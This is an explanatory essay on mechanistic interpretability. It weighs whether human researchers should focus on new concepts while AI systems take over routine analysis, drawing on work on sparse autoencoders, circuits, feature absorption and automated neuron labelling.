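# Assigning humans to concepts and AI to routine analysis in interpretability research

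## The proposal and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers called parameters, but they do not choose what the network learns, and they find out afterwards what it can do. Behavioural tests record the network's outputs for a finite list of inputs, but they cannot establish which mechanism produced those outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

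Much of the work of closing that gap is repetitive. A researcher picks a part of the network, guesses its role, runs the standard tests and moves on to the next part. AI systems can already do some of this. One proposal is that human researchers should leave the repetitive analysis to AI and work on concepts and theory now, because the field lacks concepts and AI systems will be late to supply them.

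### Basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and a unit that produces one of them is called a neuron. Suppose that one neuron's activation is large whenever the current token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and that changing the activation by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. The first observation alone would be a correlation, but Barez and colleagues treat the two together as enough to say that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue.

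In this example, blueness is a feature, a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally. A feature need not have its own neuron. Researchers more often look for it as a direction in the activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons that varies in strength. They do not agree on the exact definition of a feature. In *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, Bloom uses "feature" only for the property and calls the internal representation a "latent".

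Few neurons are as easy to interpret as the blue one. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to humans. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. The popular explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons can represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, the pair means "dog"; if A is at 1 and B at 0.5, it means "apple"; three more combinations cover three more concepts. But features stored this way can interfere with each other. When "dog" and "heart" are active together, their patterns may add up to something close to "apple". This interference is manageable if only a few features are active at once.

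Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns from examples. In its standard form it computes a vector of strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then a reconstruction x̂ = Df + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity small:

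‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For a layer of 512 neurons, the dictionary might have 4,096 entries, or 131,072. Ideally, a polysemantic neuron's several meanings end up in separate entries that a person can label. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this method can resolve superposition in language models at scale and without human labels. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features SAEs extract may have no causal role in the model, or may be illusory.

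Features are what a computation works with, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do it by adding and carrying. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned to do it with a Fourier transform instead, representing numbers through waves of different frequencies. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

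Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by interfering with it. Ablation removes the component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero or its average. Patching replaces the activation with one from another input. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", saves one component's activation, and inserts it into a run on the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model now answers "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Other components may carry the same information. Barez and colleagues count this among the main limits of mechanistic explanation, because an explanation can identify a real causal pathway and still omit others that contribute to the same behaviour.

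### A finished study, stage by stage

The argument for reassigning researchers depends on distinguishing conceptual work from routine analysis. Conceptual work proposes or revises the field's ontology (the basic units and relations researchers use to describe a network), its theory, or its standard for a good explanation. Routine analysis applies an accepted ontology and method to new cases.

Barez and colleagues list work on the indirect object identification circuit among the studies that extended circuit research to language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, describes this circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 components that together find the names,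 discount the repeated one, and output the other.

**Choosing the units.** Before they could measure anything, the researchers had to decide how to divide the network into parts. They chose attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, but they could have chosen neurons or directions in the activations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. This stage is conceptual, even though Wang and colleagues took the choice from earlier work. The choice is also open to challenge, since Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads are polysemantic too, and are no better than neurons as units of interpretation.

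**Choosing the behaviour.** The sentence about Mary and John is a good object of study because the small model handles such sentences well, a program can generate thousands of them from templates, and a single number measures how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one. A new behaviour is a new case for an existing ontology, so this stage is routine by the definition above. But it is the least mechanical of the routine stages, because the researchers had no accepted method for choosing a behaviour worth studying.

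**Finding the components.** Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with unrelated names, then copied one head's output from the second run into the first, along a single path to a later component. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the model's output, then for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards. Path patching was new with this study, and devising it took more than applying an accepted method, but running it is routine. Researchers have since written circuit-discovery software that runs this kind of search, although Barez and colleagues note that most of these methods explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour that spans many tokens is still hard to trace.

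**Naming the roles.** Some heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and Wang and colleagues called these "name movers". Others detect that a name has occurred before, and a further group uses this to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Matching a head to a description of this kind is routine labelling. But when the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads took over the job and the model still preferred the right name. To explain this, they had to add "backup name movers", a role defined only by what a head does when another head is missing. Allowing such roles slightly changes what can count as a description of a component, so this part of the stage is conceptual.

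The study tested its circuit against three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour with all the other heads ablated, complete if it and the full model respond alike when the same heads are removed from both, and minimal if every head in it makes a difference. On average the circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. It did less well on completeness, since a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model quite differently. Measuring a circuit against these criteria is routine, but choosing the criteria is conceptual because it determines what a good explanation has to achieve.

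Some of the conceptual work therefore came in the middle, prompted by an unexpected ablation result, and some came at the end, in the choice of tests. Sharkey and colleagues describe the general procedure in three steps: decompose the network, describe the parts and validate the descriptions. If validation fails, they add, researchers can improve either the descriptions or the decomposition. Improving a description is usually routine, but improving the decomposition may mean changing the ontology. Somebody has to decide which to improve in the middle of what looks like routine analysis. This is a difficulty for any plan that gives the routine stages to AI systems and the conceptual ones to people.

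### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the strategy runs as follows.

1. A deeper understanding of neural networks needs concepts that the field lacks.
2. AI systems will be late to produce those concepts, well after they can do routine analysis (the late-concepts premise).
3. AI systems can take over routine analysis now or soon.
4. Human conceptual work is worth more if people do it early.

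Therefore human researchers should move to conceptual work now.

Each of the four premises can be false while the others are true, and the consequences differ. If the first is false, researchers spend their time on concepts nobody needed, when it would have been enough for AI systems to apply existing ones to many thousands of cases. Whether it is false depends largely on what "understanding" means. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. By that definition, existing concepts would be good enough if they gave good enough predictions, even if a theorist found them crude.

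Still, there is evidence for the first premise. In a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, Sharkey and colleagues say that the field's methods need conceptual improvement and that current ways of decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. But they also call for practical improvements, so the review does not show that missing concepts are the field's biggest obstacle. Barez and colleagues come closer to the premise when they observe that networks may represent things people have no words for, and that most research has kept to concepts people readily understand.

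If the late-concepts premise is false, AI systems start to propose good ontologies at about the time they learn to trace circuits reliably, and human researchers have no special reason to choose concepts over other work. The third premise can fail if the AI systems' analyses turn out to be unreliable. In that case, the people who could have done or checked those analyses have left for theory. If the fourth premise is false, researchers lose little by waiting. They could take up conceptual work later, with stronger AI assistance and a better idea of which concepts are missing.

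The second and third premises together imply that AI will reach different stages of research at different times. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) break knowledge production into stages and find that the returns to AI tools are uneven across science in general, with strong aids for design, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and subtler ones for generating questions. This pattern is at least consistent with the strategy. But the economists treat AI as a way to augment researchers, not to fully automate their work, and handing over the routine stages completely would require something closer to automation.

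The four premises also leave out an assumption. The conclusion follows only if the researchers who now trace circuits would be any good at producing concepts. Some of them no doubt would be.

### Where the idea has appeared

Two forum discussions contain much of the argument. The earlier one began with *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Replies refer to the programme's summer 2023 cohort as upcoming, which dates the exchange to the first half of that year or slightly before. According to the letter, automated and black-box approaches to interpretability were, strategically, the only ones that made practical sense to develop.

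A commenter who posts as Hoagy disagreed because of an experiment he had run at a weekend hackathon. (He is probably Hoagy Cunningham, a co-author of the paper by Huben and colleagues; the forum name and subject match, but the exchange does not confirm it.) He had built a basic system that asked ChatGPT to interpret individual neurons, and it found meaningful correlations for one or two neurons in every 50. He was most struck by how inadequate it was to ask which concept a given neuron corresponds to, and he concluded that the field needed much better theory before it could automate. He thought AI might one day make the theoretical progress too, but that seemed harder and further off than handing over well-established methods.

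This comes close to the first two premises and gives some support to the third. The evidence is slight because it comes from one person's weekend with a chatbot from early 2023, and the low success rate could mean either that the labeller was weak or that single neurons were the wrong thing to label. Hoagy favoured the second explanation, and polysemanticity is a good reason to. The field was already moving in that direction. The forum's collection of posts on *Sparse Autoencoders* includes an interim report from December 2022 on taking features out of superposition, and fuller results followed in September and October 2023. In this case, changing the unit from neurons to features gave automated labelling better targets.

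His recommendation was milder than the strategy's conclusion. He wanted to combine manual interpretability with mathematical theory and toy examples. Manual work would not be the largest part, but he did not suggest giving it up. His comment led to a note in the letter, which credits Hoagy with the reminder that manual work still matters as a way to ground scientific theories of neural networks, and advises researchers to choose experiments that test a particular theory's predictions. On that view, some hands-on analysis is part of conceptual work, and a researcher who stopped doing it would have less evidence to build theories on.

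The later discussion dates from 2025. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* asks whether human and AI contributions to alignment research add up or multiply each other. One reply sets out what people should work on before AI systems take over much of the research, and sorts it into three groups:

- problems that people must solve before they can use AI to speed up research safely and usefully, such as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is hard for humans to check;
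- problems that AI will find hard to speed up, for which the reply gives "very conceptual stuff" and policy as examples;
- problems that a few years of effort could turn from hard to speed up into easy, with the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, as the example.

The strategy is best suited to the second group, and the reply assumes that conceptual problems belong there. It offers no evidence for the late-concepts premise. It doesn't rank the groups, but it does say that the work will look very different depending on a problem's group.

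The third group suggests a different aim for conceptual research, which is to find concepts that make the rest of a problem easy to hand over, even if they are not the deepest ones available. Sparse autoencoders, for example, turned the vague question of what a network's units are into a quantity that a computer can minimise, and much of the work after that was engineering. The first group is harder to fit into the strategy because it includes checking whether an AI system's account of a circuit is true, which is neither routine analysis nor, for the most part, conceptual work. The four premises compare only those two kinds of work, so even if all four are true, a researcher might do more good by checking AI systems' accounts.

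## What counts as conceptual work in interpretability

A manager who adopts the strategy has to sort projects into two kinds before anyone starts them, so the definition of conceptual work needs a test that applies to a single project. One such test is whether the method fixes the possible answers in advance. In routine analysis, it does. An attention head belongs to the circuit or it doesn't, and a label predicts a unit's activations well or badly. Work is conceptual if accepting its result means adding a possible answer, removing one, or changing what would count as evidence for one. The discovery of backup name movers in GPT-2 small meets this test, because no list of roles had included a head that matters only when another head is missing.

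### Three borderline cases

A new loss function for a sparse autoencoder can fall on either side. The standard loss penalises the sum of the strengths, Σ|fᵢ|, and as a side effect training makes the strengths too small. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. This changes how well the SAE works, but the claim behind it stays the same: an activation vector is a sum of a few directions. TopK is therefore engineering within an accepted ontology. Now suppose that a researcher sorts the dictionary entries into perpendicular pairs, allows negative strengths, and uses this penalty instead:

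λ Σ √(aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the strengths of the two entries in pair j. The penalty is now the same for all vectors of a given length in a pair's plane, regardless of direction. The unit of description is now a plane, where both length and angle can carry information. The two changes need about the same amount of code, but only the change to planes is conceptual.

A researcher can't tell from the loss whether either change has improved anyone's understanding. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team advised people in its Transformer Circuits Thread to keep inspecting SAE features by eye, because the loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are and may stop being a guide at sufficient scale.

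A new faithfulness metric is conceptual work if it rules out explanations that the old metric accepted, by detecting a flaw the old metric could not. A metric that only estimates the same quantity more efficiently or with less noise is routine. The completeness criterion in the study of GPT-2 small was conceptual because it exposed a weakness in a circuit that had scored well on faithfulness.

Noticing that a label fails on rare inputs is routine, and an AI system can do it. Deciding what to conclude is harder, because the failure is at first compatible with three explanations. The label may be wrong and need rewriting, or the SAE may need more training. The third explanation, and the only conceptual one, is that no label would have fitted because a dictionary entry is the wrong kind of thing to label.

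### Two faults that may lie in the ontology

David Chanin and colleagues ran into this problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They wanted to compare SAE entries with a property that a program can check, the first letter of a word. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S, and it was active on many of them but not on "short". An entry specific to "short" was active instead, and its direction already included the initial S. Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption, because the specific entry had absorbed the general one.

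A small calculation shows why training produces it. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for the word "short", where p and q are perpendicular unit vectors. The relevant part of the activation is p on "sun" and p + q on "short".

- A dictionary with the entries p and q needs both of them for "short", each at strength 1. The penalty is 2λ.
- A dictionary with the entries p and (p + q)/√2 needs only the second entry, at strength √2. The penalty is about 1.41λ.

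Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, and both have a penalty of λ on "sun". Training favours the second dictionary because its penalty on "short" is lower, as its S entry does not activate on that word. More data would not change this, since "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove it.

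One response is to keep describing activations as a flat list of directions and fix the training objective. In a Matryoshka SAE, for example, the first few entries must reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes them to keep general features. The other response is to reject the flat list, because "short" falls under "starts with S" and a flat list can't represent that hierarchy. The first response would look right if the fixed objective worked everywhere. Until then, a safety team that relies on an entry labelled "deception" has to worry that the entry won't activate on special kinds of deception.

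The other fault is that an SAE's dictionary depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. If dictionary entries were the network's own units, two runs with different seeds should find much the same entries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the seed, and matched the entries by direction. Only about 30 per cent had a counterpart in the other run. SAEs with the older penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE should be treated as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

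This result could also have a technical explanation. Training may get stuck in different places from different starting points, or the network may have many more features than the dictionary has room for, so each run picks a different subset. If the second explanation holds, researchers who pool entries from more and more runs should eventually stop finding new ones. If new entries keep turning up without limit, the network more likely has no fixed list of features to find. Barez and colleagues list both absorption and instability among the failure modes of SAEs, which leaves open whether the solution is a better SAE or a different ontology.

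### Directions or curves

One version of the "no fixed list" explanation is that some features are curves. Researchers call the standard view, that features are directions, the linear representation hypothesis, and nearly all work with SAEs relies on it. Joshua Engels and colleagues found exceptions, which they reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). Several language models place the days of the week around a circle. With perpendicular directions u and v, and days numbered t = 0 to 6, the position of a day is roughly

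r · (cos(2πt/7) · u + sin(2πt/7) · v)

Adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle and found that the models use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

An SAE can represent such a circle with several straight entries, each active on a short stretch of it. Another run might place its entries at other points, which would produce seed instability even if nothing went wrong in training. In posts from May 2026, the interpretability start-up Goodfire made the related argument that SAEs can capture curved shapes with straight lines, though not in the obvious way, and that this "tiling" accounts for many of their common problems. By then the company had moved from SAEs to studying geometric structure in activations. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire explain why in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview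 with The Cognitive Revolution.

Good reconstruction doesn't settle the question, because enough short straight pieces will fit any curve, and a defender of directions can also describe the circle as two directions that happen to work together. Interventions separate the views better. If the circle is the real unit, moving an activation along the arc from Monday to Thursday should take the model through Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight line between the same points passes closer to the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. But a researcher has to know about the circle before trying this. It was easy to guess that the days of the week form a circle, but nobody has a similar guess for most of what a model represents, and a search over all possible curves will always find one that fits.

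### Activations or parameters

Directions and curves both describe activations, the values a network computes on particular inputs. The parameters determine how it computes them. A dictionary of activations may list everything a layer represents without showing how the next layer uses any of it. It may also reflect the data more than the network, since entries can arise just because certain words often occur together.

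Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, interviewed Sharkey about a method that starts from the parameters instead. It splits the full list of parameters θ into components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The method requires its components to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means that they sum to θ, which is a different sense of the word from the one used for circuits. Nothing is therefore left over, whereas an SAE always leaves part of the activation unexplained. Minimal means that a few components are enough to produce the network's output on any single input. Simple means that each component involves as little machinery as possible. Suppose that a network can add numbers and spell words. If P₁ alone is enough for sums and P₂ alone is enough for spelling, the method has found two mechanisms.

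Those who prefer to decompose activations can argue that their methods have worked on larger models. By 2024 Anthropic had extracted millions of features from a commercial model, while the first tests of parameter decomposition used toy networks. One reason is that each component in the original version of parameter decomposition is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components for a network with a billion parameters would mean storing a trillion numbers. Later versions need less storage.

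Cost will probably fall further, but there is also a conceptual difficulty. Merging two mechanisms that always run together improves minimality, while keeping them apart improves simplicity. The boundary between mechanisms therefore depends on how much weight the researcher gives each requirement. Absorption came from a similar trade-off, in which a preference for few active parts determined what the parts were.

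### What makes an explanation complete

Whatever the units are, researchers also need to know when they have found enough of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a demanding measure. Researchers replace the activations at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction of them and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. They then estimate how much computing power it would have taken to train an ordinary model that is equally bad. By his estimate, the best SAEs of the time reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Studying circuits requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further.

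Most papers had reported the loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are the hardest to achieve. He added that an SAE might miss half or nine tenths of the features and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, broadly agreed but also wanted to measure whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each entry to be active. An SAE could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, accepted the point about loss but found it hard in practice to convert loss into computing power. He thought that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality, and that SAEs could be useful tools regardless. So a complete explanation might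 be one that preserves the model's performance, one in which every part has an exact description, or one that is good enough for a stated purpose.

The technical obstacle is that averages hide rare features. If a feature is active on one token in ten million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0000005, which no experimenter would notice. The features that matter most for safety may well be this rare, since the situations that call for them would seldom arise. Chris Olah of Anthropic goes further in a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he allows that much of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

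Opinions about which problems matter have also changed quickly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah introduced a list of five hurdles by saying that he would have named the key open problems differently a year earlier. The team asked readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting, so they are weak evidence. Still, a human who started on the most pressing conceptual problem in mid-2023 might have found by mid-2024 that Olah considered a different one more pressing.

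### The argument that existing concepts are enough

Premise 1 looks safe if the field cannot agree on its units or on when an explanation is finished, but the trouble might come from having abandoned a good ontology too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire takes this position in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He had earlier helped make the case for superposition, and he now thinks he and others misread the evidence. He thinks most individual neurons are legible, so researchers can study them and their connections directly, without first training an SAE.

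His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers presented it as a clear case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory explainer, describes how researchers ruled out a shared quality such as sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, images of snakes and ferrets should also have activated it, but reportedly only images of cats and cars did.

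Cammarata looked again at an image grid he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing it might show, and saw a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it ignores the face of a dobermann. These are good tests because we would expect this behaviour from a V-shape detector but not from a detector for two arbitrary objects. The earlier test was well designed, but it could only rule out shared qualities that somebody had thought of. Cammarata reports more than a hundred similar neurons in the same model, each detecting a pose that different objects share. Head Topics also reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say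 that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of earlier research at that company, reports that changing one mathematical function in language models raised the share of interpretable neurons with little or no loss of performance. The Anthropic researchers measured this with randomised and blinded experiments, which guard against seeing what one hopes to see. They also warned that the change might make some features readable by hiding others.

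For modern language models the evidence is more preliminary. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the main figures from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In the audit, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

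He attributes the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to strings of apparently random characters, which turned out to be encoded text containing "pr" words.

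#### How much the figures can bear

Several news reports compare these numbers with a much lower one from 2023, when Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7 per cent). Hindustan Times now reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning.

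The sample is large enough to estimate such a share to within about four percentage points, but the two studies measured different things. A neuron with one main function can fail the 2023 test if its weaker activations, or its offshoots, account for much of the variation. Thezvi makes the same complaint about comparing the 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen, and those figures also come from two different models. Better tools have surely raised the number, but the reported figures don't show by how much.

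Nanda's objection is also about the definition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several examples still looked polysemantic to him. The more offshoots a definition allows, the easier it is to find one main job for any neuron. The V shape holds up against this objection because it predicts which new images will activate the neuron. "Do it yourself" is less convincing because nobody who knew only about "iy" would have predicted it.

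Other critics doubt that legible neurons would mean people understood the network. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. That figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be true if knowing what a neuron responds to is a tiny part of knowing what the network does with it. Even a perfect label for each neuron would not show what neurons do in combination. Nanda gave Hindustan Times a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world whenever it and a neuron for socks are active together.

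The evidence that neurons are mostly clean also leaves part of the superposition hypothesis untested. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often conflate. Polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons, while superposition is a claim about a layer's whole activation space. Superposition can therefore hold where single neurons have no special status, such as in the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its results.

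People outside interpretability were the most enthusiastic about the essay. Thezvi quotes one observer who said half of the reaction came from OpenAI staff who do no interpretability work and treated the essay as a revelation, while interpretability researchers called it fine. Commercial interest may have played a part, since OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. That is harsh on the InceptionV1 work, because other researchers can check the images and retrained models, but it is a fair warning about language models until the promised technical paper appears. Cammarata himself calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

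If he is right, premise 1 is much weaker. The next step would be what he calls rapid normal science, with experiments "at agentic scale", and AI systems could do most of it with neurons as the units. But he reached that conclusion through conceptual work, by the test above, because he replaced one ontology with another and added a relation between a neuron's jobs that no one had considered. His essay is therefore weak evidence that concepts don't matter, and better evidence that the missing concept may be simple and that an older ontology may supply most of it.

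### Whether the field already has a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and model solutions that let scientists get on with detailed work. People often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no such framework yet, and this is a common reason for wanting more conceptual work. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disagrees. He thinks the field took a paradigm from computational neuroscience and has since gone through two waves within it. The first treated neurons as the basic units, and the second relied on superposition and SAEs. He thinks the second wave is now in crisis because its concepts can't explain some results, and that a third may be close. He warns that his argument is vague, leaves out nuance and depends on definitions readers may reasonably reject.

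Daniel Tan defended nearly the opposite view a year earlier in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*. He worries that researchers lack the abstractions to understand what they see. In his example, a researcher studies a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it is polysemantic, when in fact it is entropy. Tan also recalls a thought experiment in which neuroscientists apply their methods to a microprocessor. They disable parts one by one, much as interpretability researchers do with ablation, but fail to learn how the chip works, even though engineers understand it completely.

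In both the entropy example and the V shape, two responses that seemed unrelated turn out to be one. But entropy took physicists decades to develop, while Head Topics reports that Cammarata saw the V in about five seconds. The work this strategy assigns to people may require years of theory if the concepts interpretability lacks are like entropy, but may not if they are mostly like the V.

A comment on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* asks what researchers should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than none. Kuhn's account suggests an answer. Without a paradigm, people gather facts more or less at random, and adding AI systems would produce more facts without direction. A paradigm gives routine work a direction even when it is in crisis, and that work turns up the anomalies that eventually force a change. Absorption, for example, could count as an anomaly only because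 researchers had a definite expectation of how an SAE entry would behave. Sharkey's diagnosis therefore supports premise 1, since a crisis calls for new concepts, but it gives routine analysis a larger part in producing them than the strategy does. Adam Shai, who replied to Sharkey, is less hopeful about what the field has inherited from computational neuroscience, because that discipline has struggled to understand brains for many years.

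### Separating conceptual work from inspection

Assigning concepts to people and analysis to AI is a problem if concepts come out of analysis, because people who stop doing the analysis may stop having the ideas.

The concept of superposition, for example, began as a description of something odd in a particular set of connections. Barez and colleagues recount how, in 2015 and 2016, researchers who examined neurons by hand found some that track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Work on image models continued in the same way. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and others described neurons that responded to unrelated things. They also followed the connections from a clean car detector into the next layer and saw the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed to be mainly about dogs. They called this superposition. A mathematical treatment with toy networks followed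 in 2022.

Absorption has a similar origin. Chanin and colleagues got the idea by looking at which words an entry for the letter S missed and what was active in its place. They also had a score for how well the entry tracked the letter, but from a middling score alone they might have concluded that the entry was mediocre.

Olah and Adam Jermyn defend this way of working in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), an informal note from Anthropic. They argue that an observation can be strong evidence without statistics if it shows a structure too rich to be an artefact of the method. They call this the signal of structure. The first people to see cells under a microscope, for example, could be sure they had found something before they knew what cells were for. A summary score usually discards this kind of evidence because someone chose beforehand what it would measure.

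The objection to the strategy is that people who hand over inspection to AI lose the raw material for concepts, and newcomers also lose the training that teaches them what a normal result looks like. Hoagy anticipated the first problem by recommending that researchers keep some manual work alongside the theory.

The reply is that AI systems can show people far more anomalies than they would find alone. A person who spends five minutes on each neuron would need more than 25,000 hours to get through GPT-2 XL. AI systems could check every neuron and give people the hundred whose labels fail worst. Cammarata's recent work supports this reply to some extent, since Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to study GPT-2 XL.

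But the field has already tried one such survey. In 2023, OpenAI used automated labelling to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and for about 302,000 of them the explanation captured half of the variation or less. These anomalies did not lead anyone to recursive generalisation. According to IBTimes UK, the results strengthened the belief that models put unrelated ideas into the same neuron. Researchers could tell from a low score that an explanation had failed, and they used the theory they already held to account for the failure.

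The reply therefore works only if people still read the underlying examples, such as the images, the missed words and the odd strings, and not just the table of scores. That is a much smaller job than analysing every neuron by hand, and AI systems can prepare most of it. But people doing the conceptual work would still be doing some of what counts as routine under the strategy.

The part of the objection about training is harder to judge, and Cammarata's own experience offers some support for both sides. He had spent thousands of hours with InceptionV1 before he saw the V, and perhaps that practice helped him recognize it. But he had also looked at the same grid hundreds of times believing the neuron was polysemantic, and a newcomer without that belief might have seen the V much sooner.

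## Labelling features and tracing circuits with AI agents

Premise 3 is that AI systems can take over routine analysis now or soon. Researchers have been automating labelling, one part of that work, since at least 2023. Labelling is the easiest part to hand over because people choose the units (neurons or SAE entries), the question (what makes this unit active?) and the metric (how well a label predicts activation) before the AI system starts.

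### The labelling pipeline

A typical pipeline has five steps.

1. A program runs the model under study on a large collection of text and records how active the feature is on each passage.
2. It selects a few dozen of the most strongly activating passages and marks the tokens where the activation peaks.
3. A language model reads them and proposes a short label, such as "words about sailing boats".
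4. Another language model, the judge, receives only the label and a shuffled set of new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
5. The program compares these predictions with the recorded activations and computes a score.

Suppose the new set has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and the judge correctly sorts 42 of the first kind (84 per cent) and 45 of the second (90 per cent). The balanced accuracy is the average of those two percentages, 87 per cent, while random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Some researchers instead use the F1 score, which combines precision (42 of the 47 passages the judge picked do activate the feature) with recall (the judge found 42 of the 50 that do). Here the F1 score is also about 0.87.

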